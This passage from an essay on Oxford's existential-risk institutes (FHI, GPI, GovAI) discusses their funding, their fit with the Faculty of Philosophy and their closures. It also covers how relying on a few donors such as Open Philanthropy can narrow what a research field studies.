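| FHI | 2005–2024 | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | £1.3 million from James Martin, 2006–2012 | The university closed it on 16 April 2024 |
| GPI | 2018–2025 | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million from two private donors | Closed at the end of July 2025 |
| GovAI | Since 2017 | FHI until 2021, then independent | Began as an FHI programme | Still active, with 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025 |

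Willing donors were not enough to keep FHI open. Open Philanthropy could pay for 33 researchers, but it could not make the faculty appoint anyone. Its 2018 grant involved what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. FHI even asked the foundation to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but the request went down badly.

Fit with the host department is a better explanation, at least until 2024. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did work that looked much more like ordinary academic research than FHI's did. According to GPI's list of publications, its researchers wrote for journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and the *Journal of Philosophy*, and its junior economists moved to universities such as MIT, Stanford and Chicago. Much of the philosophy of AI risk in earlier sections came from GPI, including Thornley's work on shutdown, Thorstad's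 paper on the intelligence explosion and the survey by Bales and two colleagues. In November 2024, Ough called GPI "less zany" than FHI and noted that it had survived the faculty's bureaucracy.

GPI closed eight months later. Its page gives the date but no reason, so its donors, the faculty or its own researchers might have made the decision. A good fit may explain why GPI could continue while FHI was declining, but it was not enough to keep GPI open for more than seven years, whereas FHI lasted nineteen despite being an awkward fit.

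GovAI left the faculty and then thrived, which fits the idea that FHI's main problem was its host. According to GovAI's annual report for 2025, its alumni have gone to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute. But governments and companies suddenly wanted to know about GovAI's subject, so it might have done well inside the university too if the faculty had let it hire. Forethought, another research organisation outside the university, has also avoided needing a faculty's approval. However, a non-profit cannot award doctorates or give anyone tenure.

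Three institutes are too few to separate these explanations, and all three began in one faculty. A better test would include institutes with different hosts and funders. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started in 2012, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its first executive director. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016 with a grant of £10 million. At Berkeley, Russell's centre may have an easier relationship with its host than FHI had, because computer scientists can publish technical work on AI safety at their own field's conferences. For each institute, a researcher would need to know when its funding was due to end and who could refuse an appointment, as well as whether it survived.

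Closure is also a poor measure of whether an institute was worth funding. Sandberg thinks FHI could have achieved far more, but he also warns that organisations can outlive their purpose and keep using money that would do more good elsewhere. FHI's former members took its ideas with them. Jan Leike helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, and Katja Grace, working with Owain Evans and others, began the project that became AI Impacts. Toby Ord still works in Oxford, on AI governance at the Martin School. Philosophers can move their work more easily than chemists, who may have to stop if they lose their laboratory equipment.

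She loses her colleagues. FHI's researchers met around whiteboards every day, and Sandberg says he often failed to reach his own office because somebody drew him into a conversation. One member told him that nobody could recreate the institute by copying its organisation, since it depended on having the right people and the right intellectual culture. If so, closing such an institute means losing more than the posts, and a donor could not easily reverse that loss with another £13 million.

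### Relying on a few donors

In 2021 the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised their own field for depending on a few funders, which they thought narrowed what people study. This can happen without any donor interfering, because researchers who know that one foundation pays for most of the work have a reason to propose what they think it will like and to keep their doubts about its priorities to themselves.

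Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of supporting an unusual but good proposal. If there are ten funders and they decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But if all ten take advice from the same person, the chance is little better than with one funder, so counting funders can make a field look more open to such proposals than it is.

Depending on a few donors is also risky because a donor's money can disappear. In the summer of 2022, many people in FHI's building, including some of its staff, were travelling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to spend heavily on the long-term future. His business collapsed in a huge fraud that autumn, the money vanished, and the reputations of the people he had supported suffered.

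FHI's history partly answers the criticism. Sandberg points out that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a proven record, a clear target and an obvious place in one discipline, and that FHI at first had none of these. In its early years it had several funders, but they steered its research towards human enhancement and insurance. Later it had one dominant donor and more freedom to choose its own topics. So more funders do not guarantee a wider range of research if each pays only for its own project.

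This shows that a field may need a few adventurous donors to get started, but not that it should keep relying on them. Once other funders take a subject seriously, its researchers have less excuse for depending on one foundation.

Another reply is that donors with strong views have paid for people who disagree with them. Open Philanthropy helped to start GPI, where many researchers thought that protecting the long-term future was extremely important. Yet Thorstad published *High Risk, Low Reward* and *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* while he was there, and both papers attack common arguments for spending money to reduce existential risk. The institute probably would not have supported him if it had wanted only agreeable conclusions.

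Still, Thorstad was answering questions that the donors already cared about. A funder can accept any answer and still narrow a field by choosing which questions to fund. GPI lists 40 works of philosophy under future generations and existential risk but only six under political philosophy, although who should control a powerful technology is a political question. An institute is entitled to specialise, and this would not matter if institutes with other interests were just as well funded, but it matters more when most institutes in a field depend on the same donors.

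Sandberg advises anyone starting another FHI that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. An endowment would fit this advice best, because a donor cannot take back the capital when a researcher reaches an unwelcome conclusion. But the university would still decide whom to appoint, and FHI was left with money it could not spend because its university had the power to refuse appointments.
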